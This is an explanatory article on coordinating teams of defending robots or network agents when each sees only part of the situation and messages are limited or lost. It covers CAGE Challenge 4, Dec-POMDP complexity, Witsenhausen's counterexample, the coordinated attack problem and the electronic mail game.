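# Multi-agent defence under partial observability and limited communication

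## What defenders can see and what they can tell each other

Multi-agent defence is the protection of an area or a computer network by several autonomous robots or programs that work as a team. The defenders share one goal, such as stopping every intruder, but each usually observes only part of the situation, and the communication links between them have low capacity, deliver messages late or fail. Much of the theory and many training methods make the simplifying assumption that every defender always knows the whole situation. The central question is how many of the results still hold without that assumption.

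### Robots on a perimeter, programs in a network

In perimeter defence, a team of robots must intercept intruders before they enter a protected region. *CARE* (Vijay, Gurumurthy and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem on a disc. The defenders move along its rim, while intruders appear at random times on a wider circle and travel inward. A defender detects all teammates and intruders within a fixed radius, and nothing beyond it. So it may not know that an intruder is approaching the far side, or that a teammate out of view has already set off after the same intruder.

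Teams often assign intruders by auction, with defenders exchanging bids until no two claim the same intruder. Other teams divide the perimeter into sectors and keep adjusting the borders together. Both methods need messages just when intruders are closing in. When Vijay and colleagues removed the messages from an auction in simulation, the share of intruders caught fell by 16 percentage points, although the robots saw and moved as well as before. A policy the same researchers designed to work without messages caught slightly more than the auction did with all of its messages. Losing communication therefore need not reduce captures if the team's method doesn't rely on it.

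The network case is *CAGE Challenge 4* (CAGE 4), a public competition from TTCP, a defence research partnership of five English-speaking countries. Five software agents defend a simulated military network divided into security zones. Four of them guard one zone each, and the fifth guards three at headquarters. At each step, an agent receives the phase of the mission, the state of its firewalls, two yes-or-no flags for every machine it guards (one for a suspicious process and one for a suspicious connection), and an eight-bit message from each of its four teammates. It receives no alerts from a teammate's zone, though attackers spread from zone to zone. The flags are also unreliable, since about 1% of ordinary users' actions set off a false alert and an attacker's slow scan of a machine goes undetected three times in four.

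Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, also found that the documented observation does not show whether an agent is still busy with an earlier action. Actions take time (restoring a machine takes five steps), and the simulator discards any order the agent gives in the meantime, so the agent has to remember what it started and when. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production use whose response policy came from reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). The evidence for such defenders comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks.

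### Eight limits

"Partial observability and limited communication" covers at least eight separate limits, three on what a defender sees and five on what it can tell the others. A method that addresses one limit may not help with another.

Limited sensing range and noise are different problems that call for different remedies. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) simulated perimeter defence with a large language model (LLM) choosing each defender's tasks. A defender has a 60-degree field of view that reaches 35 units into an arena 100 units wide. It senses intruders without error inside that wedge and sees none outside it. A network agent in CAGE 4 can see every machine in its zone, but the reports are sometimes wrong. More sensors would help the perimeter defenders, while the network agent needs a closer look at a suspicious machine, which takes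 two time steps.

A defender's view of its teammates can also be limited. The robots in *CARE* lose sight of a teammate beyond the detection radius. In the simulations by Ullah and colleagues, defenders always know one another's exact positions and headings, even when no link connects them, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. A defender that knows where its teammates are heading can guess part of what they intend, so these simulations may understate how much broken links would harm a real team.

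Messages can also be too small. In *CAGE Challenge 4*, a zone can have up to 16 machines, so the two flags for each machine would take up to 32 bits. A message holds only eight, so the sender must choose what to leave out. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) distinguishes this bandwidth limit from lossy communication, in which messages are subject to interference, delay or loss. Much of the learning research on constrained communication addresses bandwidth and assumes that messages arrive immediately and intact.

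Messages are delayed even in the "ideal" network of Ullah and colleagues, where each link takes one round of 0.1 seconds to cross. Messages are usually lost whole. In the channel that *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) describes, a packet arrives intact or not at all, and under severe interference the loss rate runs from 60% to above 90%. Radio range adds a limit that depends on where the defenders stand. *Distributed Multi-Coverage for Robot Swarms* (2026) gives each robot one radius for sensing and another for communication, so a neighbour can report things that the robot cannot sense itself.

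Ullah and colleagues measured the effects of several of these limits separately on the breach rate, the share of episodes in which an intruder got through. When each exchange had an independent 30% chance of failing, no team's breach rate changed by more than 2 percentage points. When the same average loss came in bursts, the rate rose by 10 points for a team in which one commander gives all the orders. A short radio range raised that team's rate by 18 points. A team that settled its conflicts by auction did no worse under either condition. With only 60 episodes per team and condition, these estimates are very uncertain, and only the 18-point increase is distinguishable from zero, barely (95% confidence interval 1 to 36).

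The attacker can also jam messages or use a captured defender to send false ones. In the same simulations, when one compromised defender shifted an intruder's reported position by 10 units, the commander's breach rate rose by 12 points, though the interval again included zero. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, add that under area-wide jamming, agents' actions can affect whether they can communicate later. Earlier models assume that agents' actions cannot change the channel.

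Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, observe that limits on sharing information rarely apply before a cooperative team starts to act. Defenders can therefore usually agree on a joint plan before play and follow it without exchanging messages. Communication is limited mainly during play, but even without messages, a defender can infer something from what it sees a teammate do.

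### From one decision-maker to a team

The standard mathematical models differ in who observes what. The simplest is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which a single decision-maker observes the full state. An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). The future depends on the past only through the present state, so a policy, the rule for choosing actions, needs only the current state as input.

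In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) the agent does not see s. It receives an observation o from a set Ω, with probability O(o | a, s′), and must act on the record of everything it has seen and done. The record keeps growing, but the agent can replace it with a belief b, which assigns a probability b(s) to each state. After each action and observation it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

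b′(s′) = O(o | a, s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum is the probability that the next state is s′, before the agent takes the new observation into account. The factor in front of it weights s′ by how well it fits that observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2014) explains that this belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing else in the history would improve the decision. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) applies the model to an earlier challenge in the CAGE series, in which a single agent defends the whole network.

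A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, extends the model to a team. Bernstein and colleagues write it as ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O⟩. I is the set of agents, and agent i has its own actions Aᵢ and possible observations Ωᵢ. The transitions T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) and the shared reward R(s, a₁, …, aₙ) depend on what all the agents do, and O(o₁, …, oₙ | a₁, …, aₙ, s′) gives the probability of each combination of observations. Agent i's local history hᵢ is everything it has observed, received and done so far. Its policy πᵢ maps hᵢ to an action, and the team looks for the joint policy (π₁, …, πₙ) with the highest expected total reward. The attacker's behaviour is part of T and may be random, but it does not adapt to the defenders' plan, because an adaptive attacker would make the problem a game.

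Three levels of observability recur in this literature. Under full observability, each defender can determine the complete current state from its own observation, including the attacker's position and its teammates' situation. Under joint observability, the defenders could determine the state only by pooling their observations. Partial observability is the general case, in which each defender receives a local and possibly noisy observation.

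In *Decentralized stochastic control*, Mahajan and Mannan (2013) use the term "information structure" for the specification of who knows what, and when. The possibilities range from each defender knowing only its own history to each knowing everyone's. In between, defenders may receive their teammates' histories k steps late, or all together every k steps. Al-Husseini and colleagues note that a Dec-POMDP and its centralised counterpart, in which the agents pool their observations, have the same underlying model. They differ only in the histories the defenders can act on.

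A defender on a team needs beliefs about its teammates as well as the state, because the reward for its action depends on what they do at the same moment, and they act on histories it cannot see. Seuken and Zilberstein (2012), in *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs*, therefore use a belief about both the state and the other agents' policies. Even when the team has fixed every policy in advance, a defender must still estimate what its teammates have observed to predict what their policies will prescribe.

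Choosing the policies is harder, since the best policy for one defender depends on the policy of the other. Mahajan and Mannan explain that the usual method, which works backwards one decision at a time, fails because the future reward that one controller should expect depends on the strategies of the rest. The team has to judge a plan as a whole, and finding the best one is computationally far harder than for a single agent. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) describes the task in terms of an imaginary coordinator who knows only what all the agents know in common. This isn't enough to choose the right action for each agent, so the coordinator gives each one a rule of the form "if you have seen this, do that".

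### Three gates

Suppose an attack comes at gate A, B or C, each with probability 1/3. Defender 1 sees only gate A, and defender 2 sees only gate B. They win if and only if both go to the attacked gate. The situation is jointly observable because their combined views always identify that gate. If both defenders knew the full state, they would win every time.

Suppose the defenders can agree on a plan before play but can't exchange messages afterwards. Under the best plan, defender 1 goes to A if it sees an attack there and to B if it sees nothing. Defender 2 goes to B if it sees an attack there and to A if it sees nothing.

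| Attack at | Defender 1 sees | Defender 1 goes to | Defender 2 sees | Defender 2 goes to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | attack | A | nothing | A | win |
| B | nothing | B | attack | B | win |
| C | nothing | B | nothing | A | loss |

This plan wins 2/3 of the time, and no plan does better. Defender 1 sees the same thing, nothing, whether the attack is at B or at C. It must go to the same gate in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them. Random choices do not help, because a randomised plan is an average of fixed plans and none of those exceeds 2/3. (Against an attacker who picks the gate on purpose, randomising does matter.)

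The example also shows why a defender needs more than a belief about the state to choose well. When defender 1 sees nothing at A, it assigns probability 0 to A and 1/2 each to B and C, so B and C look equally good. But if defender 2 goes to A whenever it sees nothing, defender 1 wins half the time by going to B and never by going to C.

Suppose defender 1 can now send one bit to defender 2, either "attack at A" or "no attack at A". Defender 2 then always knows the attacked gate, from the message, from its own view or by elimination. The team still wins only 2/3 of the time, because defender 1 receives no message, still cannot tell B from C, and still has to be at the right gate.

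If each defender sends the other one bit, both know the gate and win every time. More generally, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) prove in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* that if messages are free, instant and reliable, and can carry a whole observation, the team's problem reduces to a single-agent POMDP, and under joint observability to an MDP.

Information therefore helps only if the teammate who must act on it also has the information needed to do so. How much information the team lacks depends on the task as well as on the sensors. If the rule is changed so that one defender at the attacked gate is enough, the team needs no messages. Defender 2 always stands at B, and defender 1 goes to A if it sees an attack there and to C if it does not. This stops every attack, even though each defender sees only as much as before.

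### Results that assume the full state

A full-observability result is a theorem, algorithm or trained policy derived on the assumption that every defender sees the complete current state. A simple example is "Both defenders go to the attacked gate and always win." Such a result can fail to transfer to partially observable settings in three ways.

The defenders may be unable to execute the strategy. The rule "go to the attacked gate" depends on the state, but each defender can act only on its local history. Defender 1 has the same history under two of the three attacks, so in those two cases it cannot tell which gate to go to.

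Defenders may instead use a substitute, with an estimate in place of the true state or a guess in place of an agreed assignment, but they then lose the guarantee. In the gates example, the best substitute wins 2/3 of the time, whereas the original always won. Ullah and colleagues give a larger example, in which defenders don't know what their teammates have chosen. On an undamaged network, their auction team never had two defenders on the same task in 2,035 checks. With the auction messages switched off, each defender still computed its bids and took the task it rated highest, and at least two defenders were on the same task in 68% of checks.

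Finally, a policy learned from a full-state strategy may perform badly even if that strategy is flawless. Suppose each defender at the gates learns by copying a teacher who sees everything. When defender 1 sees nothing at A, the teacher sends it to B half the time and to C half the time, so it learns to choose between them at random with equal probability. Defender 2 likewise learns to choose between A and C when it sees nothing at B. The pair then wins half of the attacks at A, half of those at B and a quarter of those at C, or 5/12 overall. Defenders who had planned together around their own limited views would have won 2/3, so copying the teacher loses them an extra one in four episodes.

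## How hard it is to plan for a team with split information

The two defenders at the three gates can easily plan around their limited views. Each defender acts once, after one of two observations, and can go to any of three gates, so it has 3² = 9 possible plans. The pair has 81 joint plans, few enough to check by hand. With a few more steps, there would be too many joint plans to check, and it has been proved that no algorithm can quickly solve every planning problem for teams in general.

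### Counting plans

A defender that receives no messages acts on its own history of observations, so its complete plan is a tree. The tree contains a first action, then an action for each possible first observation, then one for each possible sequence of two observations, and so on. With two possible observations at each step, a plan for T steps has 1 + 2 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1 decision points. With three actions available at each point, there are 3^(2^T − 1) plans.

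| Steps | Decision points | Plans for one defender | Joint plans for two defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | about 4.8 million |
| 4 | 15 | about 14 million | about 206 trillion |

With three actions and two possible observations, each extra step squares the number of plans for one defender and then triples it. The number grows even faster when there are more possible observations. In CAGE 4, a zone can have 16 machines, and the two flags on just one machine give four possible observations. With three actions, a three-step plan for that one machine has 21 decision points, and there are about 10 billion such plans.

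Planning for a team is harder than planning for a single agent facing a POMDP because a change on one branch of a defender's tree can alter the best choice on many branches of its teammate's. The defender therefore can't work through its tree one branch at a time, as a single agent can. The number of trees alone does not explain the difficulty, since a single agent has just as many to choose from.

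Improving one defender's plan at a time does not solve the problem either. Suppose both defenders at the gates always go to C. They win 1/3 of the time, and neither can do better by changing its own plan, because the other never leaves C. Yet a different pair of plans wins 2/3 of the time. Plans like the first pair, which *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* calls "person-by-person optimal", in general fall short of the best joint plan.

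### Complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs as the description of the problem gets longer. For planning, the question takes a yes-or-no form: is there a plan with an expected reward of at least K? Three classes matter most here:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as a time proportional to the square or cube of the length of the description.
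- PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if that takes exponential time.
- NEXP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in exponential time, where the solution itself may be exponentially long.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning over a finite horizon is P-complete for MDPs and PSPACE-complete for POMDPs. In 2002, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that such planning is NEXP-complete for Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Without that limit, the problem is at least as hard.

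Since P and NEXP are provably different, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP. For POMDPs, such an algorithm is very unlikely but has not been ruled out. Most theorists believe that NEXP also differs from EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. If so, planning for a team takes more than exponential time in the worst case. Over an infinite horizon, planning is undecidable even for a single agent with a partial view, meaning no algorithm solves it correctly in every case. However, Bernstein and colleagues give a policy iteration method that comes within any chosen margin of the best value in finite time, provided that later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

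### A tiling puzzle for two agents

Bernstein and colleagues proved that team planning is this hard by converting a tiling puzzle, already known to be NEXP-complete, into a team problem. The puzzle consists of a set of tile types, rules about which types may lie next to or above each other, and a board of n by n squares with a prescribed tile in one corner. The task is to decide whether tiles can fill the board without breaking a rule. The number n is written in binary, so 21 digits are enough to specify a board of about a trillion squares.

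The simplest version of the proof is in a 2000 conference paper of the same title, which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman reposted in 2013. The environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its own square without knowing the other's. The team's reward is 0 if the two answers could belong to the same valid tiling, which requires identical tiles for the same square, compatible tiles for neighbouring squares, and the prescribed tile for the corner. Otherwise the reward is −1.

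An agent's plan must therefore contain an answer for every square on the board, and each answer must fit whatever the other agent might say about any other square. Two plans that never fail must describe the same valid tiling of the whole board. The team can achieve an expected reward of 0 exactly when such a tiling exists, so deciding whether the team can do this is as hard as the puzzle. If the agents could tell each other their squares, they would only need to find two tiles that fit together.

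Planning remains hard even when a team is jointly observable, meaning that the agents' pooled observations reveal the full state. The construction of 2000 is not jointly observable, because neither agent sees how the two squares relate. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman made it so by adding a third agent that observes everything but has only one action and cannot affect anything. Planning for the team of three is just as hard as before, because the agent that knows the state cannot tell the others.

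That argument left open whether planning is easier for two jointly observable agents. The 2002 paper showed that this case is NEXP-complete too. The difficulty was that the agents' combined observations must reveal how their squares relate, but seeing this before choosing their tiles would give them an advantage. Bernstein and colleagues therefore changed the order of events. The agents choose their tiles and then repeat their squares bit by bit, and only afterward does the environment compute whether the squares are equal or adjacent.

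To deter an agent from lying about its square, the environment stores one randomly chosen bit of each agent's square and penalises the agent for repeating that bit wrongly. It shows the stored bit only to the other agent. The two agents together still observe the whole state, but neither knows which of its own bits the environment will check, so any lie risks a penalty.

### Defenders that do not affect one another

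Planning becomes easier if each agent has its own part of the state and the parts do not interact. Goldman and Zilberstein define two conditions. Transitions are independent if each part changes only through its own agent's actions:

P(s₁′, s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) = P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) · P₂(s₂′ | s₂, a₂)

Observations are independent if each agent's observations depend only on its own part of the state and its own action. The agents are still a team because the reward can depend on what both do. In Goldman and Zilberstein's example, two robots that cannot see each other try to meet on a grid.

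If such a team is also jointly observable, each agent knows its own part of the state exactly and does not need to remember its history. Its plan needs one action for each local state and time step, instead of one for each history. For a robot with 20 possible positions and 10 steps, that is 200 actions, while a plan that depended on every possible history of positions could need more than 500 billion.

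Under these conditions the planning problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete, which is still hard because nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem. Goldman and Zilberstein show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time under further restrictions, for example when all actions cost the same and the team has a single goal state. Without independence, the problem remains NEXP-complete even if the team has a common goal.

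Many defence problems violate these conditions. In CAGE 4, attackers spread between zones, so an agent that fails to clean a machine can affect its neighbour's zone. Robots on a perimeter may move independently, but the intruder belongs to neither robot's part of the state. Goldman and Zilberstein assume that every change in the system results from the agents' own actions, which rules out an intruder that moves by itself. Their easier cases are a better fit for robots searching separate areas than for robots responding to the same attacker.

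### Free messages and costly messages

If messages are free, instant and noiseless, the team can plan as a single agent without a central computer. After each step, every defender broadcasts its observation, runs the same single-agent algorithm on the shared history and carries out its own part of the best joint action. Planning is then PSPACE-complete instead of NEXP-complete, or P-complete if the team is jointly observable.

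Even then, a large team can be difficult to plan for, because "polynomial" means polynomial in the size of a table that lists every joint action. Five defenders with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions at every step.

When messages carry a penalty, the team must also plan when to send them. Suppose the team scores 1 for winning at the gates and loses c for each message. Without messages, the defenders win 2/3 of the time, so they score 2/3 on average. If both always report what they see, they always win but send two messages, so they score 1 − 2c. This is better than sending no messages only if c is below 1/6.

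The team can use fewer messages if each defender sends one only when it sees an attack. If neither sends one, both know that the attack is at C. The team still always wins, but it sends only 2/3 of a message on average, so its net value is 1 − 2c/3. Messages are now worthwhile up to c = 1/2. This plan needs a reliable link, because if a message is lost, the other defender will wrongly conclude that its teammate saw no attack.

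Goldman and Zilberstein show that letting agents send messages at a penalty does not reduce the worst-case complexity of planning. The penalty can be so high that sending a message is never worthwhile, so planning without messages is a special case of planning with them. For jointly observable teams with independent transitions and observations, planning is NP-complete with or without these messages.

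They also ask what the agents should send. If every message carries the same penalty and the team is jointly observable, no language does better than sending the latest observation. If longer messages carry larger penalties, a robot may do better to send one coordinate of its position instead of two. They assume that each exchange reveals the full state to everyone. A one-byte message about 16 machines cannot reveal that much, so the result gives little guidance on how to use the messages in CAGE 4.

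### When an action is also a message

Defenders can communicate through their actions as well. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen constructed a small problem in which this changes the form of the best plan. It has two stages:

1. Chance draws a number X₀ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Controller 1 sees X₀ exactly and adds U₁ to it, giving X₁ = X₀ + U₁. This costs k²U₁².
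2. Controller 2 sees X₁ with random noise added, Y = X₁ + N, where N has standard deviation 1. It subtracts U₂ at no cost, leaving X₂ = X₁ − U₂. The team pays X₂².

The team wants to minimise the expected total cost:

J = k² E[U₁²] + E[X₂²]

Controller 1 has perfect information but incurs a cost for acting, while controller 2 can act at no cost but has only a noisy observation. The system is linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. Linear rules are optimal for such problems when information is classical, meaning that each controller also knows everything that earlier controllers knew. In that case, controller 1 would do nothing, and controller 2 would know X₀ and subtract it, for a total cost of 0.

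*A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) works through the standard case (σ = 5, k = 0.2) when controller 2 does not know X₀. If controller 1 still does nothing and controller 2 subtracts its best estimate, the cost is about 0.9615. The best linear rules reduce this only to 0.96.

A simple nonlinear rule achieves a cost below 0.3742. Controller 1 moves the number to 4 if it is positive and to −4 if it is negative. Controller 2 then subtracts 4 if its noisy reading is positive and −4 if it is negative. It subtracts the wrong value only if noise larger than 4 flips the sign of the reading, which happens about three times in 100,000. Nearly all of the cost comes from controller 1 moving the number to 4 or −4.

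A linear rule can only stretch or shrink the distribution of X₀, so many possible values remain too close together for controller 2 to tell apart through the noise. The nonlinear rule leaves a wide gap between two values. Controller 1's action therefore both changes the state and informs controller 2 about it. A robot on a perimeter could similarly travel farther than it otherwise would to reach one of a few agreed positions, so that a teammate with a poor view can tell which side is under threat.

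The example also shows how poorly a full-information plan can perform when an estimate replaces the true state. The original plan has a cost of 0 when controller 2 knows X₀. The adapted plan has a cost of 0.9615, more than two and a half times that of the two-value rule, because controller 1 had no need to signal in the original plan and still doesn't signal in the adapted one.

The gap between linear and nonlinear rules can be much larger. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) gives a case with k = 0.01 and σ = 500. The best linear rule has a loss of nearly 1. A nonlinear rule that moves the number to the nearest of a row of values about 9.9 apart has a loss of about 0.0009, more than a thousand times smaller.

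Linear rules are still optimal in part of the range, which Lu and Li (2026) determined exactly in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. If σ is at most 1/2, a linear rule is optimal for every positive k. For larger σ, it is optimal only if k reaches a threshold, which rises towards 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5, their formula gives a threshold of about 1.98, far above the standard case's k of 0.2. They prove that below the threshold, no optimal rule for controller 1 belongs to a very broad class of well-behaved functions. This rules out a simple exact formula, though simple rules may still come close to the optimum.

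With more stages, even the best linear plan can change abruptly when the variance of X₀ changes slightly. Zhu and Başar studied a three-stage version numerically. In the best linear plan they found, the first two controllers share the work only if the variance is between about 21.9 and 28.2. Below that range, controller 1 does nearly all the work, and above it, both leave the work to the last controller, with an abrupt change at each boundary.

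Adding a communication channel helps only if the channel is good enough. Grover and colleagues report that linear rules become optimal again when the controllers have an extremely fast, perfectly reliable link of unlimited capacity. With a noisy link, nonlinear rules can still outperform linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. In a related paper, *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, Grover and Sahai (2010) found that the advantage can be equally large when an adversary chooses a disturbance of limited size, so it does not depend on the noise being Gaussian or even random.

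### Information that arrives before its effects

A team has partially nested information if, whenever agent A's action can affect what agent B observes, B also knows whatever A knew when it acted. Signalling through actions is then pointless because B already knows everything A could convey. As Lu and Li recount, Ho and Chu proved that linear rules are optimal for Gaussian teams with quadratic costs and partially nested information. Witsenhausen's problem is not partially nested because controller 1's action affects controller 2's observation, but controller 2 never learns X₀.

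In a network, the condition would require a defender's complete records to reach its neighbours no later than the effects of its actions. If an agent blocks traffic between two zones and a neighbouring agent sees connections disappear, the neighbour would by then need to have everything the first agent knew when it decided to block the traffic. The one-byte messages in CAGE 4 are too small to carry this information.

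### Planning from common information

Many teams share some of their information, for example through reports that arrive two steps late. The common-information method splits what each defender knows into a common part, which all defenders have, and a private part. It then recasts the team's problem as a POMDP for an imaginary coordinator. The coordinator gives each defender a rule, called a prescription, that assigns an action to each possible value of that defender's private information.

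The team doesn't need a real coordinator, because every defender has the common information and can use it to work out the same prescriptions, then apply its own. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* proves that the two problems are equivalent, because every joint plan for the team corresponds to a plan for the coordinator with the same expected cost. The coordinator's belief assigns probabilities to the state and to every defender's private information. This belief summarises all the common information, so algorithms for ordinary POMDPs apply.

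The same paper gives a small example of the savings. Two controllers each see one common bit and one private bit, and each chooses between two actions. A rule for one controller must cover four cases, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules and 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator can treat each value of the common bit separately, so a prescription covers only two cases. That gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs for each value, or 32 for both.

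The savings shrink as the private part grows. Suppose each defender has three actions and two possible observations, and learns the others' observations and actions after a delay. With a delay of one step, only the current observation is private, so each defender has 3² = 9 possible prescriptions. With a delay of two steps, there are four private cases and 81 prescriptions. At three steps there are 6,561 prescriptions, and at four about 43 million. Bernstein and colleagues describe a similar problem with an earlier algorithm for agents that share information every K steps. The number of states in that algorithm grows doubly exponentially with K.

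If the defenders share nothing, the prescriptions must cover their entire histories and the method saves nothing. If they share everything at once, a prescription is just an action and the team can plan as a single agent would. Mahajan and Mannan list several intermediate cases that researchers had handled with variants of the method, including delayed sharing, periodic sharing and belief sharing.

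The method requires every defender to have the same common information. If a report reaches one defender but not another, the two may compute different prescriptions, and their actions may no longer be coordinated.

### What the worst case leaves open

NEXP-completeness describes the worst case across all Dec-POMDPs, including ones as contrived as the tiling problem, so it does not show that any particular defence problem is hard. If one defender at the attacked gate is enough, an easily found plan stops every attack. A simulated defence task that a policy without memory can solve is also far from the worst case.

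Computational difficulty also does not measure how much split information harms a team's performance. The original gates problem has only 81 joint plans, but the best of them still loses a third of the time. Witsenhausen's problem is very hard to solve exactly, but good plans are easier to find. Grover and colleagues found numerically that rules based on evenly spaced values have a cost at most eight times a lower bound on the optimal cost.

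In the worst case, though, even approximating the best plan is as hard as finding it, according to a proof by Rabinovich and colleagues that Goldman and Zilberstein cite. A guarantee that an approximate plan is good must therefore rely on some special feature of the problem, as it does for Witsenhausen's.

In practice, designers can limit each defender's memory. In the policy iteration method of Bernstein and colleagues, a plan is a small machine with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the action, and each observation moves the machine to another state. The plan stays small enough to store and execute however long the mission lasts, but it may be worse than the best plan with unlimited memory. Choosing some actions at random can help such a defender avoid repeating a harmful loop that it cannot remember entering.

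The best plan for a Dec-POMDP, which assumes the attacker does not adapt, can also do very badly against an attacker that does. In the gates example, the plan that wins 2/3 of the time against random attacks always loses at C, so an attacker who knew the plan would always attack there.

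## What unreliable and hostile links rule out

Suppose the link between the defenders at the gates, which delivered every message before, now sometimes loses one. Defender 1 sees an attack at A and tells defender 2, and they win only if both go there. Defender 1 can't tell whether the message arrived, so it waits for an acknowledgement. Defender 2 can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, so it waits for a reply. However many replies they exchange, the sender of the last one can't tell whether it arrived.

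### Two generals

Jim Gray formalised this difficulty in 1978 as the coordinated attack problem. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) calls it the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. Two generals camp on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if both attack at once, but a general who attacks alone loses. They start with no plan to attack, so one of them must propose it, and they can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

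Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that the generals can never attack with a guarantee of attacking together. Suppose some exchange of messages were enough, and consider the last message in it. Its sender attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other general must attack even if that message goes missing. The exchange therefore works without the last message. The same argument removes the next-to-last message, and so on until none remain. But with no messages, the second general has never heard of the plan. The proof applies even when every message gets through, because the generals must allow for the possibility that one did not.

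Halpern and Moses trace the failure to a lack of common knowledge. Write Eφ for "everyone knows φ" and E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ". A fact is common knowledge if the whole endless series holds:

Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

Each delivered message adds at most one level to the series. Halpern and Moses show that whenever the generals attack under a correct protocol, the attack is common knowledge. They also show that if messages may fail to arrive, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages. The same is true if every message eventually arrives but may take arbitrarily long.

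Even a small uncertainty about delivery time is enough to prevent common knowledge. If a message takes either no time or ε seconds, each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another ε seconds. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the agents never reach it. If they share a clock and the sender stamps the message with the time t, the fact that it was sent becomes common knowledge at t + ε.

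Defenders with a shared clock can agree before play to change posts together at five o'clock, without sending any messages during play. Over a lossy link, however, they can't be certain of making a joint move that depends on something only one of them has seen. Allowing one defender to arrive late does not help, because Halpern and Moses prove that no protocol can guarantee that if one defender makes such a move, the other eventually will too.

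### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that many levels of knowledge may work much less well than common knowledge. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Rubinstein's Proof*, work through a version in which two players each choose A or B. The situation is type 1 with probability 0.51 and type 2 with probability 0.49. Each player earns 2 if both choose A in type 1 or both choose B in type 2. Choosing A in type 2 earns 0, and a player who chooses B alone loses 4.

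Only player 1 learns the type. If it is type 2, her computer sends a message to player 2's computer, and the two computers then automatically confirm each message they receive until one gets lost. Each message has a small probability ε of getting lost.

If player 2 has received nothing, the situation is probably type 1, so he chooses A. If player 1 has sent one message and received no confirmation, either her message or the confirmation went missing. It was more likely her message, with probability 1/(2 − ε), because a confirmation can go missing only if her message arrived. Player 2 has then probably received nothing and will choose A, so she would lose more than 1 on average by choosing B and nothing by choosing A. She therefore chooses A. The same reasoning applies after any larger number of messages. In the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player gains by leaving),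 both always choose A, however many confirmations they have received.

This result depends on each player maximising her own payoff. A team that adds the two payoffs and commits to a plan beforehand can do much better. For example, player 1 can choose B whenever the situation is type 2, and player 2 can choose B whenever she receives any message. This plan fails only if the first message is lost. With ε = 0.1, it earns the pair about 3.6 on average, compared with 2.04 for always choosing A. The electronic mail game is therefore a stronger warning for two companies that each defend their own network than for a team with one shared reward.

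### Repeating messages

Halpern and Moses note that generals who accept a small risk can coordinate with high probability. If a link loses each copy of a message independently with probability 0.1, it loses all three copies with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. Defender 1 can send three copies and go to the gate without waiting for a reply, and it will arrive alone about once in a thousand attacks. If the link loses 90% of its traffic, Defender 1 must send 66 copies for the same reliability.

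Repetition works only if the losses are independent. If one outage blocks all three copies of a message, and such outages happen a tenth of the time, the failure rate stays at 0.1. An attacker who jams the link can cause this kind of outage at the worst moment for the defenders.

In 1996 Varghese and Lynch studied an attacker who chooses which messages arrive but can't read them. Their protocol runs for a fixed number of rounds, R:

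1. One defender picks a secret number k between 1 and R at random and includes it in its messages.
2. Each defender keeps track of its "information level". It reaches level 1 when it has heard, directly or through others, from every teammate, and level 2 when it knows that all of them have reached level 1. Higher levels work the same way.
3. After the last round, a defender acts only if it knows k and its level is at least k.

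The defenders' final levels differ by at most one, no matter which messages the attacker blocks. The defenders disagree only if k equals the higher level, and because the attacker does not know k, this happens with probability at most 1/R.

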